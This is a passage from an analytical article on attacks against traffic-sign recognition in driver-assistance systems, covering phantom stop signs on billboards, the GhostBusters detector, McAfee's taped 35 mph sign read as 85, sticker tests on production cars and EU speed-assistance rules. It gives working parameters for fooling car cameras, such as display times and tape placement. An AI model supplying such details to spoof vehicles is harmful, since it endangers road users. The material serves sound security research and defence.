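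Cars could also corrupt the database by accident. If many use the same recognition software, they may all misread the same billboard and confirm each other's error. An advert on a moving bus is less of a problem because the cars behind it would report the number at different places, so no single position would collect many reports. The database could therefore have rejected both lottery numbers on a moving bus, but might have accepted them on a fixed poster. It would also be slow to include a new temporary limit at roadworks, unless the authority entered the limit in advance.

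The last proposal is for road signs to send their content to cars by radio. The camera would then only need to look for obstacles, and a printed number would have no effect on the speed limit. The 2022 paper names no specific weakness in this idea, but Nassi and colleagues had warned in *MobilBye* that an attacker could jam the signal, hack a transmitter or imitate one. Sayin and colleagues also warn of interference with radio messages from signs.

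Signatures would make transmitters harder to imitate, but they cannot prevent jamming. A car that lost the signal would have to rely on its camera again and could misread an advert. Each transmitter also needs power, and its message has to specify the road and direction it applies to, because cars on a parallel road may also receive it. On the website for *Phantom of the ADAS*, their earlier study of digital billboards, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues write that they expect radio links between vehicles and their surroundings to limit attacks with false images but not eliminate them.

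## A stop sign shown briefly on a digital billboard

A digital billboard can show a road sign for half a second and then return to the advert, which gives people less time to inspect the sign than if it were in a printed advert. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues inserted a brief stop sign into a video advert, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. A phantom is a flat picture of a sign or object, printed, projected or shown on a screen, that an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) treats as real.

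The researchers also proposed a defence that needs only the car's camera. It checks a sign's surroundings, surface, brightness and apparent depth, which ordinary sign recognition largely ignores.

### Half a second in a McDonald's advert

To avoid hacking a real billboard, the researchers put a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed road on their campus. It played a McDonald's advert from YouTube, which they had edited to show a stop sign in the upper left corner for 500 milliseconds. The test car was a Tesla Model X with the company's newest Autopilot computer at the time. They switched on Autopilot at the start of the road, and the car stopped for the sign.

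The researchers also tested a digital advert on the Mobileye 630 PRO, the add-on device from the lottery test. The device can only notify the driver, and it gave a false notification.

The researchers told Wired that the attack could easily be adapted to a motorway billboard, but they did not test this (*Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, reposted by Cyber@BGU). Their screen stood directly in the car's path rather than beside the road, and one successful stop is too few to establish a success rate. However, Weedman's Tesla had no trouble detecting a stop sign on a full-size roadside billboard, so the position alone probably would not prevent the attack.

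In another experiment, the researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road at night. A Model X with an older Autopilot computer braked from 18 mph to 14 mph, a much milder reaction than the full stop for the billboard. The equipment was cheap, and Cyber@BGU's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reports that one of the projectors produced only 100 lumens, far less than an ordinary household bulb.

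To hide the stop sign from people, the researchers wrote a program that looks for the parts of a video frame least likely to attract attention. One of them, Yisroel Mirsky, told Wired that the driver "won't even notice at all". That is probably true of a driver who is watching the road, but someone looking straight at the sign could easily recognise it in half a second.

### How short a display still works

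To find the shortest display time that worked on the Tesla, the researchers made 24 videos of a stop sign and projected them at 24 frames per second onto a screen 2 metres in front of the car. In the first video, the sign appeared for one frame (about 41 milliseconds) every second, at a different point each time. Each later video showed it for one frame longer, up to a full second.

The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten projector frames. It also detected some shorter ones, so an attack can work in less time, but not reliably. The later videos each contained only a few appearances, but together they had more than 100 that lasted longer than ten frames, so the result does not depend on a few chance detections. The result applies to a clear sign on a plain screen at very short range.

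The Mobileye device needed less time, an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) according to Wired. In their separate projector study, Nassi and colleagues succeeded with 100 milliseconds but not with anything shorter, and they suspected that the camera's frame rate set this limit. Their project website says that a sign shown for only 125 milliseconds stopped the Tesla, but their detailed description of the test gives 500 milliseconds. The shorter figure may be a mix-up with the Mobileye result.

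The table converts these times into camera frames at two example frame rates. The counts include only the frames a camera is certain to capture while the sign is on.

| Display time | Frames at 15 per second | Frames at 30 per second | Distance driven at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 ms (shortest success on the Mobileye, with a projector) | 1 | 3 | 1.4 m |
| 125 ms (Mobileye, according to Wired) | 1 | 3 | 1.7 m |
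| 416 ms (reliable on the Tesla) | 6 | 12 | 5.8 m |
| 500 ms (the McDonald's advert) | 7 | 15 | 6.9 m |

At 30 frames per second, a rule that requires three consecutive frames, like the one in the tracker of Møgelmose and colleagues, would accept all four phantoms. Even the roadworks recogniser's 15-frame rule would accept the sign in the McDonald's advert at that rate. These rules remove errors that flicker, but a phantom stays clear and steady for as long as it is shown.

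A longer waiting time would filter out the shortest phantoms, but an attacker could show the sign for longer. The wait would also delay the response to real signs. During a one-second wait, a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres, which matters if a real stop sign has just come into view around a bend.

How a sign appears could be a better clue than how long it lasts. A roadside sign normally starts small in the image and grows until the car passes it. The sign in the advert appeared at full size and vanished while the car was still approaching. A system could treat sudden appearance and early disappearance as suspicious, although lorries can also suddenly reveal and then hide a real sign. Wang and colleagues found that several production cars keep detected signs in memory. This helps when a real sign is hidden, but it also lets a phantom sign shown for half a second affect a car for much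 longer. The Tesla completed its stop even though the sign had gone.

### Four networks that each get a different picture

The researchers' defence, GhostBusters, checks a sign after the ordinary detector has found it. According to a 2023 patent application, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks against Computer Vision Algorithms*, the software prepares four images of 128 by 128 pixels and gives each to a separate neural network.

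The context network gets the area around the sign, about a third of the camera image in width and height. The software blanks out a square in the middle that contains the sign. The network therefore uses only the surroundings, such as a post at the bottom of the picture, to determine whether a sign would make sense there.

The surface network gets a close crop of the sign in full colour. If someone has projected the sign onto a wall or a bush, the crop also shows bricks or leaves.

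For the light network, the software makes a similar crop but replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with the highest of the three, which leaves a picture of brightness. The pattern differs between a projected sign, which emits light, and a painted sign, which reflects it.

The depth network gets a picture of movement. The software compares two consecutive frames and calculates how far each point has shifted, then shows the direction and speed of the shift as colours. This works because nearby objects move through the image faster than distant ones. If a stationary point is *x* pixels from the point the car is heading towards and *Z* metres ahead, and the car drives at speed *v*, the point moves outwards at

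x × v / Z

pixels per second. Suppose that a car is driving at 10 metres per second towards a sign on a post 20 metres away, with a house 60 metres away behind it. At 300 pixels from the centre, the sign moves 150 pixels per second and the house only 50. If the sign is a projection on the house, both move at 50. The network can detect this difference with a single camera, as long as the car is moving.

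A fifth network, the combiner, makes the final decision. It takes the values from the second-to-last layer of each of the other four networks. These values contain more information about what a network found than its yes-or-no answer does. The combiner can learn, for instance, that an odd surface matters less when the depth picture is normal. The result goes to the software that decides whether the car should brake.

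The developers could have trained one network on the cropped sign instead, but they expected it to rely mainly on brightness, the easiest clue in their data, and to learn little about the others. Splitting the inputs forces each network to use a different clue. A stop sign projected onto a brick wall can have the right shape and colours, but the surface network may detect the bricks. If the wall is smooth, that network may find nothing wrong, but the context network could still detect that the sign has no post. At least one of the four networks disagreed with the others on 90% of the images.

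### The training data and the results

The researchers recorded real signs with a dashboard camera while driving through a city at night. They recorded the phantoms by projecting 40 types of road sign onto nine surfaces and driving past them. A standard sign detector cropped the signs from both sets of video. The researchers also gave the context network random pieces of road scenes without signs, as examples of places where no sign belongs.

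They trained on 80% of the images (20,432, not counting the extra context images) and kept 5,108 for testing. The test images included phantoms on surfaces that had not appeared in training. The full system detected 99.4% of the phantoms and rejected no real signs. The patent application also lists results for smaller combinations.

| Networks in use | Phantoms detected, with no real sign rejected |
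| --- | --- |
| All four | 99.4% |
| All except context | 99.3% |
| All except surface | 98.7% |
| All except light | 98.7% |
| All except depth | 66.7% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Surface alone | 79.6% |
| Depth alone | 15.0% |
| Context alone | 4.9% |
| One ordinary network | 90.6% |

Depth is not essential, because the context and surface networks reach 98.6% detection without it. Adding the light network to those two, which leaves out only depth, reduces detection to 66.7%. Adding it to the surface network alone reduces detection from 79.6% to zero.

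How the researchers set the threshold can explain these jumps. They raised it until no real sign in the test counted as a phantom. If a combination of clues gives even one real sign a very high phantom score, perhaps because headlights make it unusually bright, the threshold has to rise above that score, and most phantoms then fall below it. A few images can therefore change a result a lot. The table is good evidence that several clues work better than one, but weak evidence about which clue matters most. Adding context, the clue a person would probably mention first, to the other three raised the result by only 0.1 percentage points.

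The rate of zero false positives should also be treated with caution, because the researchers chose the threshold using the test images. If half of those images showed real signs, the system could have a false-positive rate of about 0.1% and still wrongly reject none of them in the test. That rate would be a problem if phantoms are rare. With one phantom for every million real signs, the system would reject about 1,000 real signs for each phantom it caught.

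The table gives 90.6% for the single network, but the researchers have also published a figure of 97.6% for it, so the comparison is less certain than it looks. The four networks do better either way. They miss about a sixteenth as many phantoms as the single network if 90.6% is right, and about a quarter as many if 97.6% is right.

The researchers also applied the defence to seven existing sign detectors, and the phantoms' success rate fell from between 81% and 99.7% to less than 1% on average. They then tried eight known methods of altering an image to fool a network whose inner workings the attacker knows. Under these attacks, the combined system was on average more than 50% more accurate than the individual networks.

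However, the phantoms in the training and test sets were all projections, so these results do not measure how well GhostBusters would handle the McDonald's advert. A projected sign appears against whatever wall or tree is behind it, whereas someone who controls a digital billboard can add a post and trees to the picture and adjust the brightness. The screen is also smooth. That leaves the movement of the picture as the main clue, but the researchers acknowledge that depth is less decisive for signs than for pedestrians, because real signs are flat too.

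Speed should not be an obstacle, because the four networks and the combiner are small. Together they took 1.2 milliseconds per sign, although that was on a powerful desktop graphics card, not a car's computer.

### Printed billboards and electronic speed signs

Nobody intended the school-bus billboard that stopped Weedman's Tesla as an attack, but it was a phantom in the researchers' sense, and a good defence would reject it. Two of the four networks would probably accept it, because a printed poster has a smooth surface and, when unlit, reflects light much like a painted sign. The context network would receive part of a poster with an enormous police officer in it. It was trained on streets around real signs and streets without signs, so its output for a poster is hard to predict.

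The depth network has the best chance of telling the pictured stop sign from a real one, because the picture moves through the image together with the rest of the billboard, as a projected sign moves with its wall. But a real speed limit on a large information board also moves with its board, so the network would need examples of both to learn the difference. The printed lottery advert presents the same difficulty, though it moves with the back of a vehicle instead of a board.

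GhostBusters could also make the opposite error and mistake a real electronic speed sign for a phantom. The sign glows, and brightness is one of the clues GhostBusters uses to identify phantoms. Its number is made of points of light on a dark panel, which looks unlike painted metal. It often hangs above a motorway, while the training videos came from city streets. Three of the networks could therefore flag it as unusual, although the depth picture would still correctly show it standing out from the background.

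Rejecting a real electronic sign as a phantom could be dangerous. Road operators use these signs to lower the speed limit for congestion, accidents and fog, while a map still lists the normal limit. A car that ignored the sign would go back to the higher limit.

One solution is to train the networks on electronic signs labelled as real. This would teach the light network that a glowing sign can be genuine, making it less useful against a sign on a digital billboard. The combiner might still tell real electronic signs from billboard images by learning that a glowing number belongs on a motorway gantry and not inside an advert. Another option is to leave out the light network, which lowered detection by only 0.7 percentage points in the researchers' test. Neither option has published results for electronic signs.

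The combiner can also give a probability instead of a yes or no, so the car does not have to ignore every suspected phantom. The driving software can then respond according to the risk. If it suspects that a stop sign is false, it could warn the driver or start to slow gently while it collects more frames. A display that shows only speed limits could keep the old limit until the evidence improves.

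### A security flaw or a limit of perception

The researchers emailed Mobileye and Tesla about their findings between May and October 2019. Mobileye dismissed the projector tests, but its exact words are uncertain. Threatpost printed "no exploit, no vulnerability" as the researchers' quotation of the company. That phrase closely matches a summary of the conference call that a journalist wrote and Cyber@BGU reposted, so it may be the journalist's wording rather than Mobileye's.

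Mobileye defines "spoofing" narrowly, as an input that a person would not recognise as an attack. That definition fits the billboard better than the drone projection, because most drivers would not notice a sign that appears in the corner of an advert for an eighth of a second.

Tesla first declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign function that was in the car's software but not available to customers. The researchers replied that this did not affect how the car reacted to projected pedestrians and lane markings, and they left the stop-sign demonstration out of that version of their paper. Tesla's objection was reasonable at the time, but it became much weaker in April 2020, when the company released stop-sign control to owners.

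In October 2020, Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot is only for "a fully attentive driver" with hands on the wheel who is ready to take over. Mirsky replied that people do not use it that way, and a 2019 survey supports him. Nearly half the drivers questioned thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye answered Wired's request for comment.

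Ars Technica, reporting on the earlier projector tests, was closer to Tesla's view and judged that the car had mostly responded reasonably to deliberate attempts to confuse it. When projected lane markings led the Model X towards the wrong side of the road, the driver braked and took control, as a driver should. This defence is weaker for sudden stops, because an attentive driver can override the car but the driver behind has even less time to react.

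Nassi and colleagues do not call phantoms bugs either. On the project's website, they explain that a programmer cannot fix the problem with one extra line of code, because nobody trained the models to distinguish real objects from pictures of them. The two sides therefore largely agree on the cause but disagree on whether the manufacturer has to act. Whether the problem counts as a security flaw matters in practice because companies usually have programmes for receiving and repairing such flaws, and Mobileye and Tesla had both received these findings through theirs.

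Charlie Miller, then the lead autonomous vehicle security architect at the self-driving company Cruise, raised another objection, telling Wired that the attacks would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars because lidar measures distance and speed and is unaffected by the picture on a billboard. This objection is strong against the projected pedestrian attack, since lidar would detect only flat road. It is weaker against the stop sign attack, because a billboard is as solid as a real sign, and the car would have to check where the surface ends. The researchers did not test any car with lidar.

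A second sensor also helps only if it can override the camera. The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors, and it still braked for a flat image of a pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues think Tesla preferred to trust the camera alone when it detected a hazard. Nassi told Wired that "mitigating phantoms comes with a price" and that a car that ignores anything its other sensors don't confirm will probably have some accidents.

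### Defences since 2020

The publisher's record for the paper by Nassi and colleagues lists two newer phantom detectors from 2024, PhaDe and DeGhost. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure such a defence in a production car, on either false signs or genuine electronic ones.

Mobileye says on its investor website that it has upgraded its sign recognition to meet European safety rules. The newer version identifies whether a speed sign applies to a particular lane and can infer the limit from the scene when signs are missing. The second feature could make a 90 km/h sign on a narrow campus street look implausible. Neither feature directly checks whether a sign is a picture, and a stop sign on a billboard near a junction could be plausible for both the lane and the road.

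In tests by Ma and colleagues, some production cars still accepted false signs five years after the billboard study. But those tests used specially designed patterns, and a car that failed them could still reject a stop sign that flashes up in an advert. A more direct check would be to repeat the McDonald's test on current cars, with the screen beside the road and a genuine electronic sign for comparison.

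## A 35 mph sign read as 85 after a small alteration

A car can also get a wrong limit from a real sign that somebody has altered. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and began to accelerate. Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi described the experiment in McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Checking a sign's surroundings, as GhostBusters does, would not help because the altered sign is still in its usual place.

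### From four stickers to one strip of tape

The project took 18 months and began in a laboratory, with a classifier connected to a webcam. The classifier usually still gave the right answer when the researchers covered part of a sign or put stickers in arbitrary places. In one example, it read a 35 mph sign correctly with 95.93% confidence. It failed when they used stickers designed to exploit its weaknesses, and in the published examples it read the 35 as 45.

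The researchers next tried stickers on two Teslas from 2016, a Model S and a Model X. Both had a Mobileye camera with the company's EyeQ3 chip. The stickers worked almost immediately, but the Model X read 85, not 45. The researchers then gradually reduced the stickers from four to a single strip about 2 inches (5 centimetres) long on the 3, and the car kept misreading the sign.

The change from 45 to 85 suggests that the laboratory work contributed less than it might seem. A 3 and an 8 share much of their outline, so a small mark can make one look like the other to any system that compares shapes. McAfee could not examine Mobileye's software, so this is only a plausible explanation.

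McAfee's test log, reported in The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020), covers 125 tests on the Model X over four days, with several arrangements of tape and stickers. The researchers tested the single strip 43 times, and the camera read 85 in 25 of them (58%). With so few tests, the true rate under the same conditions could be from about 43% to 72%.

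### What the driver had to do

The misread sign could make the car speed up only if the driver switched on Tesla's cruise control by tapping a lever twice. The cruise control could take its set speed from Speed Assist, the function that determined the speed limit. Once the camera had misread the sign, the cruise control adopted the wrong speed every time, a McAfee spokesperson told The Register.

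Fortune (2020) reports that the trick worked only if the researchers repeated a certain sequence of switching on the function and meeting the altered sign. Povolny could not explain why, because the system is proprietary, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Researchers Trick Tesla into Speeding* (2020). A possible reason is that the function, as Tesla's release notes describe it, lets the driver adjust the set speed to the detected limit. The double tap would then work much like the switch that drivers use to accept a new limit in Kia's cautious version, and a driver who looked at the display before double-tapping would have seen the 85.

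In the demonstration video, the driver braked at about 50 mph, so the car never reached 85. The title of MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* is misleading, because 50 mph is the difference between the sign's actual limit of 35 and the misread limit of 85.

A car that starts at 35 mph and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared reaches 50 mph after 3.4 seconds and 85 mph after 11 seconds and 300 metres. An attentive driver therefore has time to react. The researchers expected most drivers to notice the acceleration, and added that collision avoidance or the distance control might also prevent a crash. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is twice as long at 50 mph as at 35, and nearly six times as long at 85.

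### Newer cars and the cars already sold

McAfee also tried the alteration on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, and it did not appear to work. McAfee calls this testing "very limited" and does not give the number of attempts. If the newer camera had been as easy to fool as the old one, three attempts would all have failed only about 7% of the time, so even a short test is some evidence of improvement. It is weaker evidence that no alteration would work, because McAfee had developed this strip of tape by watching how the older camera responded.

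McAfee informed Mobileye and Tesla of the problem in September and October 2019, but neither announced plans to change the existing cars. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla said it would not fix that generation of hardware. Mobileye told McAfee that its newer versions handle such cases.

Tesla had stopped working with Mobileye in 2016. McAfee found no evidence that Tesla's newest cars in early 2020 read speed limit signs, so altered signs would not have fooled them. Tesla later added the function, and InsideEVs' *Tesla Model 3 Traffic Sign Recognition Tricked With Fake Signs* covers a video of a newer car that accepted fake signs.

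McAfee put the number of vehicles with Mobileye cameras at more than 40 million, but the researchers reported the misreading only in Teslas from 2016. The acceleration also required a cruise control that could adopt the detected limit. In a car without that function, the same misreading would only put an 85 on the display.

### Could a person misread the sign too?

Mobileye dismissed the findings, saying the altered sign could also make a human driver read 85 instead of 35, CBS News reported. The claim has some basis, since the tape made the 3 look more like an 8. However, the researchers had looked for changes that would leave the 35 easy for a person to recognise, according to The Drive's *Here's What's Really Going On in That Video of a Tesla*. McAfee adds that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it.

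Neither McAfee nor Mobileye properly tested whether drivers would misread the altered sign. McAfee reports no experiment in which drivers glanced at it from a moving car, so the human error rate is unknown. If McAfee's account of people's reactions is right, the tape meets Mobileye's definition of spoofing, because people would not recognise it as an attack.

Reading a number differs from obeying it, and this is the stronger answer to Mobileye. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* argues that nearly all drivers would at least suspect a mistake. A driver who misread the 3 could still check it against the houses, the other traffic and the previous limit. The 2016 Tesla took 85 as its target speed without any apparent check of this kind.

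Mobileye also pointed out that regulators determine the lettering on road signs, so driver assistance systems focus on harder problems. That is reasonable for clean signs, but dirt, damage and graffiti can change a digit too. McAfee's webcam classifier coped well with random changes, but there are no comparable published results for the car.

### An old car and an unlikely attack

In *Researchers fool an old Tesla into misreading a speed limit sign* (2020), Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, accused the media of spreading panic. He argued that the car was old, that nobody was likely to carry out such an attack on a real road, and that an attack would be unlikely to cause any danger.

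McAfee largely agrees about the present risk. It called the work "highly academic at this time" in its report, and Povolny told Fortune that real attacks were improbable until cars became truly autonomous. The disagreement is mostly about how much attention the result deserved. The car's age is a good reason not to apply the result to new models, but it is less reassuring for owners of old ones. Cars often stay in use for well over a decade, and McAfee said the vulnerable camera was still in a sizeable share of Teslas.

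### Where a map would catch the error

In the comments under his post, Templeton describes how a detailed map would protect a self-driving car. The company first maps the road and its signs, then sends out cars with human drivers to confirm the map. Every self-driving car that follows checks it again. A difference between the map and the road is then "glaringly obvious", and the car needs remote human help only if it cannot tell what has changed.

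A car could easily detect that a reading of 85 differs from a mapped limit of 35, but it also needs a rule for resolving the conflict. Suppose the camera gives "85" a score of 0.6 and "35" a score of 0.3. The scheme of Bahlmann and colleagues multiplies the score of a plausible limit by 0.7 if it disagrees with the map, which leaves 85 ahead by 0.42 to 0.30. The map corrects the error only if the system treats 85 as implausible for that type of road and gives it a much lower weight.

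Always trusting the map is simpler but fails when the limit is new or temporary. The table compares three simple rules in four situations, with all speeds in mph.

| Situation | Map | Camera | Car follows the camera | Car follows the map | Car follows the lower number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered 35 sign | 35 | 85 | 50 too fast | correct | correct |
| New limit at roadworks | 55 | 35 | correct | 20 too fast | correct |
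| Limit raised since the last map update | 35 | 45 | correct | 10 too slow | 10 too slow |
| Number in an advert read as a limit | 50 | 30 | 20 too slow | correct | 20 too slow |

Following the lower number never makes the car go too fast in these four cases, which makes the rule attractive for a function that can accelerate. But the car would also follow false readings that are too low, such as a number on a lorry or in an advert. The rule also fails if somebody alters a temporary sign. If the map lists 55, roadworks have reduced the limit to 35 and the camera reads the altered sign as 85, the lower number is 55, which is 20 mph over the limit.

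To fix outdated maps, Templeton proposes that road workers log every change in a free phone app, and that a new sign have no legal force until it is logged. In principle, this would remove the conflict between map and sign. But it would need a change in the law, since drivers currently have to obey the sign in front of them. Human drivers would also have no way to tell a logged sign from an unlogged one, and if a worker forgot to use the app, the roadworks would have no enforceable limit.

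Many cars on sale may not check the camera's reading against another source. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer sign recognition in the US. For 12 of them, they found no evidence that the system combined the camera with a map or any other source. Manuals leave out many technical details, so some of these cars may still use a map.

### Choosing a safe speed regardless of the sign

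The other objection came from a commenter, FKA, who replied to Templeton that a self-driving car should not drive at 85 on most roads even if a sign really does give that limit. FKA thought the car should combine signs, the map, the type of road and other drivers' behaviour to choose its speed. FKA trusted maps less than Templeton did, because one false entry in a central map could affect many cars at once.

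This advice is sound for a self-driving car but harder to apply than it seems. A common rule is to drive slowly enough to stop within the visible distance ahead. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 36 metres to stop from 35 mph and about 158 metres from 85. On a straight suburban road with a clear view of 200 metres, the rule would allow 85. The limit there is 35 because a child or a reversing car could appear from the side, and the system would have to anticipate that risk from the houses and driveways.

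The car also has to keep to the safe speed or the speed limit, whichever is lower. Otherwise it could drive at 40 mph through an empty 25 mph school zone because it had calculated that 40 was safe. The 2016 Tesla was not designed to make such judgements, and its cruise control left the driver to choose a sensible speed.

### Thirty attempts to hide a sign from cars on sale

McAfee's experiment shows that one alteration worked on one generation of camera. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. The paper extended a method that Sitawarin and colleagues had tested only on their own recogniser, and reported that the altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a production car in real driving.

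Results from one car are weak evidence about others. Wang and colleagues tested four cars for their 2025 conference paper, although they studied whether stickers could make a car miss a sign, not whether stickers could change the number it read. The four cars were among these five models: a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, all from 2023, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they had used or which result belonged to which car.

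Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one car did both), which made five pairings of car and sign. The researchers tried three published attacks on each pairing. Each attack had two versions, developed on different laboratory models, which gave 30 combinations in total. They tested each combination three times on the roof of a car park, in sunshine and at 5 mph. The cars recognised every unaltered sign.

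Only two combinations hid the sign, and each did so in all three runs. Both involved stop signs and the car that could read both types of sign. In the original papers, these two attacks carried over to unfamiliar laboratory models 18.9% and 46.1% of the time. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, even though its inventors had demonstrated it on a commercial vehicle. Laboratory success was therefore a poor guide to which attack would work on which car.

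The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure is generous because they count all five brands, although they tested only four, and assume that every model of a brand uses the same system. Leaving out one brand reduces the figure to between 19% and 30%, depending on the brand.

Three runs are also too few to rule out attacks that work occasionally. An attack with a 30% chance of success fails three times in a row about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues respond that each run gave the car many chances to detect the sign, and that testing one car already took more than two hours. With 30 runs per sign, the light would have changed too much during the test.

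The low success rate does not contradict McAfee's 58%, because McAfee adjusted its alteration while watching how the car responded. Wang and colleagues developed their stickers on laboratory models, then tried them on cars whose software they could not examine. An attacker with access to the same model of car could do what McAfee did.

### A five-second approach with sign memory

Wang and colleagues think that sign memory is a major reason for the failures. Three of their four cars had it, and it lasted until the car passed the sign's position. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for no more than about three seconds. The cars with speed limit recognition displayed a new limit only when they were about halfway past the sign, because the limit takes effect there.

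The timeline follows a car as it approaches a real sign that stickers hide most of the time, and then a false sign that the car ignores most of the time.

| Time before passing the sign | Real sign, mostly hidden | False sign, mostly ignored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 3 seconds | car detects nothing | car detects nothing |
| 3 to 2 seconds | car detects the sign and stores it | car accepts the sign and stores it |
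| 2 to 0 seconds | stickers work again, but the sign stays in memory | car no longer detects a sign, but keeps the stored one |
| 0 seconds | correct limit appears | false limit appears |
| Afterwards | correct limit stays on the display | false limit stays on the display |

In both columns the car detects a sign during only one second out of five. Without memory, it would have nothing to display when it reached either sign. Memory lets it display what it detected in that one second, so the attempt to hide the real sign fails and the false sign succeeds. A display like Honda's can then keep showing the false limit long after the car has passed the sign.

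If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five independent periods, an attempt to hide a sign for the whole approach succeeds only 3% of the time, because it must work in all five periods, while a false sign is read at least once 97% of the time. A conventional test would rate both attacks at 50% because it averages the success rate over all camera frames.

Wang and colleagues applied a similar calculation to measurements on laboratory models. When the attacker knew the model, the three attacks hid a stop sign in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames on average, but the estimated chances of hiding it over a whole approach were 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. For one method, they also calculated the chance that a false stop sign would be accepted at least once, which was 87.6% on a model the attacker knew and 64.2% on unfamiliar ones. The corresponding chances of hiding a real sign were 45.1% and 12.4%.

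Their own road tests only partly support this explanation. The car without sign memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, so something else must have protected it. Both successful attacks were on a car with memory. If each attack had needed to succeed in five independent periods, with a 50% chance in each, it would have worked three times in a row in only about one case in 33,000. The car more likely missed the sign for the same reason throughout the approach, so the calculation exaggerates how hard it is to hide a sign.

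The low speed may also have made hiding the sign harder than it would be on a road. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the car had about five times as long to detect and store the sign.

When a car's readings of an altered sign disagree, the effect of its memory depends on which reading it keeps. Suppose the car reads 85 from far away, where the digits are blurred, and 35 from nearby. After passing the sign, it displays 85 if it keeps the first reading, or 35 if it replaces that with the latest one. Wang and colleagues describe both designs but did not test which one the four cars use.

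## Speed limit errors under Europe's compulsory speed assistance

When the camera and the map disagree about a speed limit, EU rules favour the sign on the road. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), gives numerical speed limit signs priority over any other information in the car. Cars need this priority at roadworks, where the map is usually out of date, but it also makes the map a weaker check when the camera has taken its number from an advert.

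### What an ISA system has to do

Every ISA system must display the speed limit it has determined, as well as warn the driver or limit the speed. It may determine the limit using a camera, a map or information from other vehicles.

The delay before a sound warning falls from six seconds when the car is only just over the perceived limit to three seconds when it is at least 30% over. A car travelling at 100 km/h that misreads the limit as 50 km/h therefore starts beeping after three seconds. The sound must stop within five seconds to avoid annoying the driver too much.

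A car with speed control has to respond within 1.5 seconds and may slow at up to 3 metres per second squared. At that rate it would slow from 100 to 50 km/h in just under five seconds. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, but the override ends if the system detects a lower limit, so a second false reading could slow the car again.

Carmakers must design the system "to avoid or minimise the error rate under real driving conditions", but the regulation sets no maximum rate. Its introduction describes ISA as a best-effort system that leaves the driver responsible and is not expected to interpret signs better than an average person. That is a reasonable excuse for misreading a bent or badly placed sign, but a weak one for treating a lottery advert as a speed limit sign, because an average person would not do that.

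An annex lists the speed limit signs of each member state and the limit that a car, bus or lorry should display after passing each one. Belgium's numerical signs, for example, run from 30 to 120 km/h in steps of ten. The annex also requires electronic signs to refresh at least 1,000 times a second so that cameras can capture them. It does not give developers a similar list of stickers, logos and adverts to ignore.

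### Why the sign outranks the map

The priority for signs comes from recital 4, in the regulation's introduction. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law but do not create duties on their own. Here, though, a compulsory test has much the same effect as a binding duty would.

A test laboratory chooses at least three different numerical signs, including an electronic one, and puts them where the car's map does not list them. In tests on public roads, the signs must differ from the usual ones. The car has to display the right number within two seconds of passing each sign, so it would fail if it always followed its map.

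The regulation gives temporary signs at roadworks as the reason for this test. But a rule that only compares the camera's speed limit with the map's cannot distinguish a roadworks sign from a poster, because in both cases the camera may report 60 and the map 100.

The poster has no legal priority, because recital 4 covers only real signs. But the car has to determine whether a sign is real before it can apply the rule, and a conflict with the map is only weak evidence that a sign is fake, as with the stop signs missing from Tesla's maps. Better maps would make that evidence stronger, which is why Templeton wanted road workers to log every change.

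The regulation allows a map that contains only the location of towns and major roads, which is little help in catching misread signs. Such a map could expose a reading of 100 km/h in a town as an error, but not a false 60 km/h on a country road. The Commission, however, regards a camera combined with satellite positioning and an up-to-date map as the most reliable design.

### Valeo's account and a sticker on a bus

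Hana Stolařová leads the development of sign recognition at the car parts supplier Valeo. In Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě*, she explains that the carmaker decides whether the software gives more weight to the map or the camera. This seems to contradict recital 4.

The compulsory sign test uses clean, undamaged signs, shown one at a time in clear weather. A carmaker could let the map override the camera when a sign is faded or the camera's confidence is low, and the car could still pass. So signs strictly take priority over the map mainly when they are easy to read. A number on a freshly printed poster is also easy to read, so the car may mistake it for a speed limit and use it instead of the map's correct one.

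Stolařová took the Czech journalists for a drive around Prague. The system correctly read a bent and faded 20 sign. When the car passed a bus at a stop, the system read a limit of 100 km/h from a sticker on the bus, although the car was in a town. According to Auto.cz, early systems often made this mistake with lorries and buses, but it has since become rare.

The bus was stationary, so a motion test would not have rejected the sticker. A map showing that the car was in a town should have been enough to reject it, so the system may have given the camera too much weight. Stolařová could not explain the error at first. She worked on her laptop, and the error did not recur on a second drive. The article does not report what she changed or whether the car passed another bus with a similar sticker.

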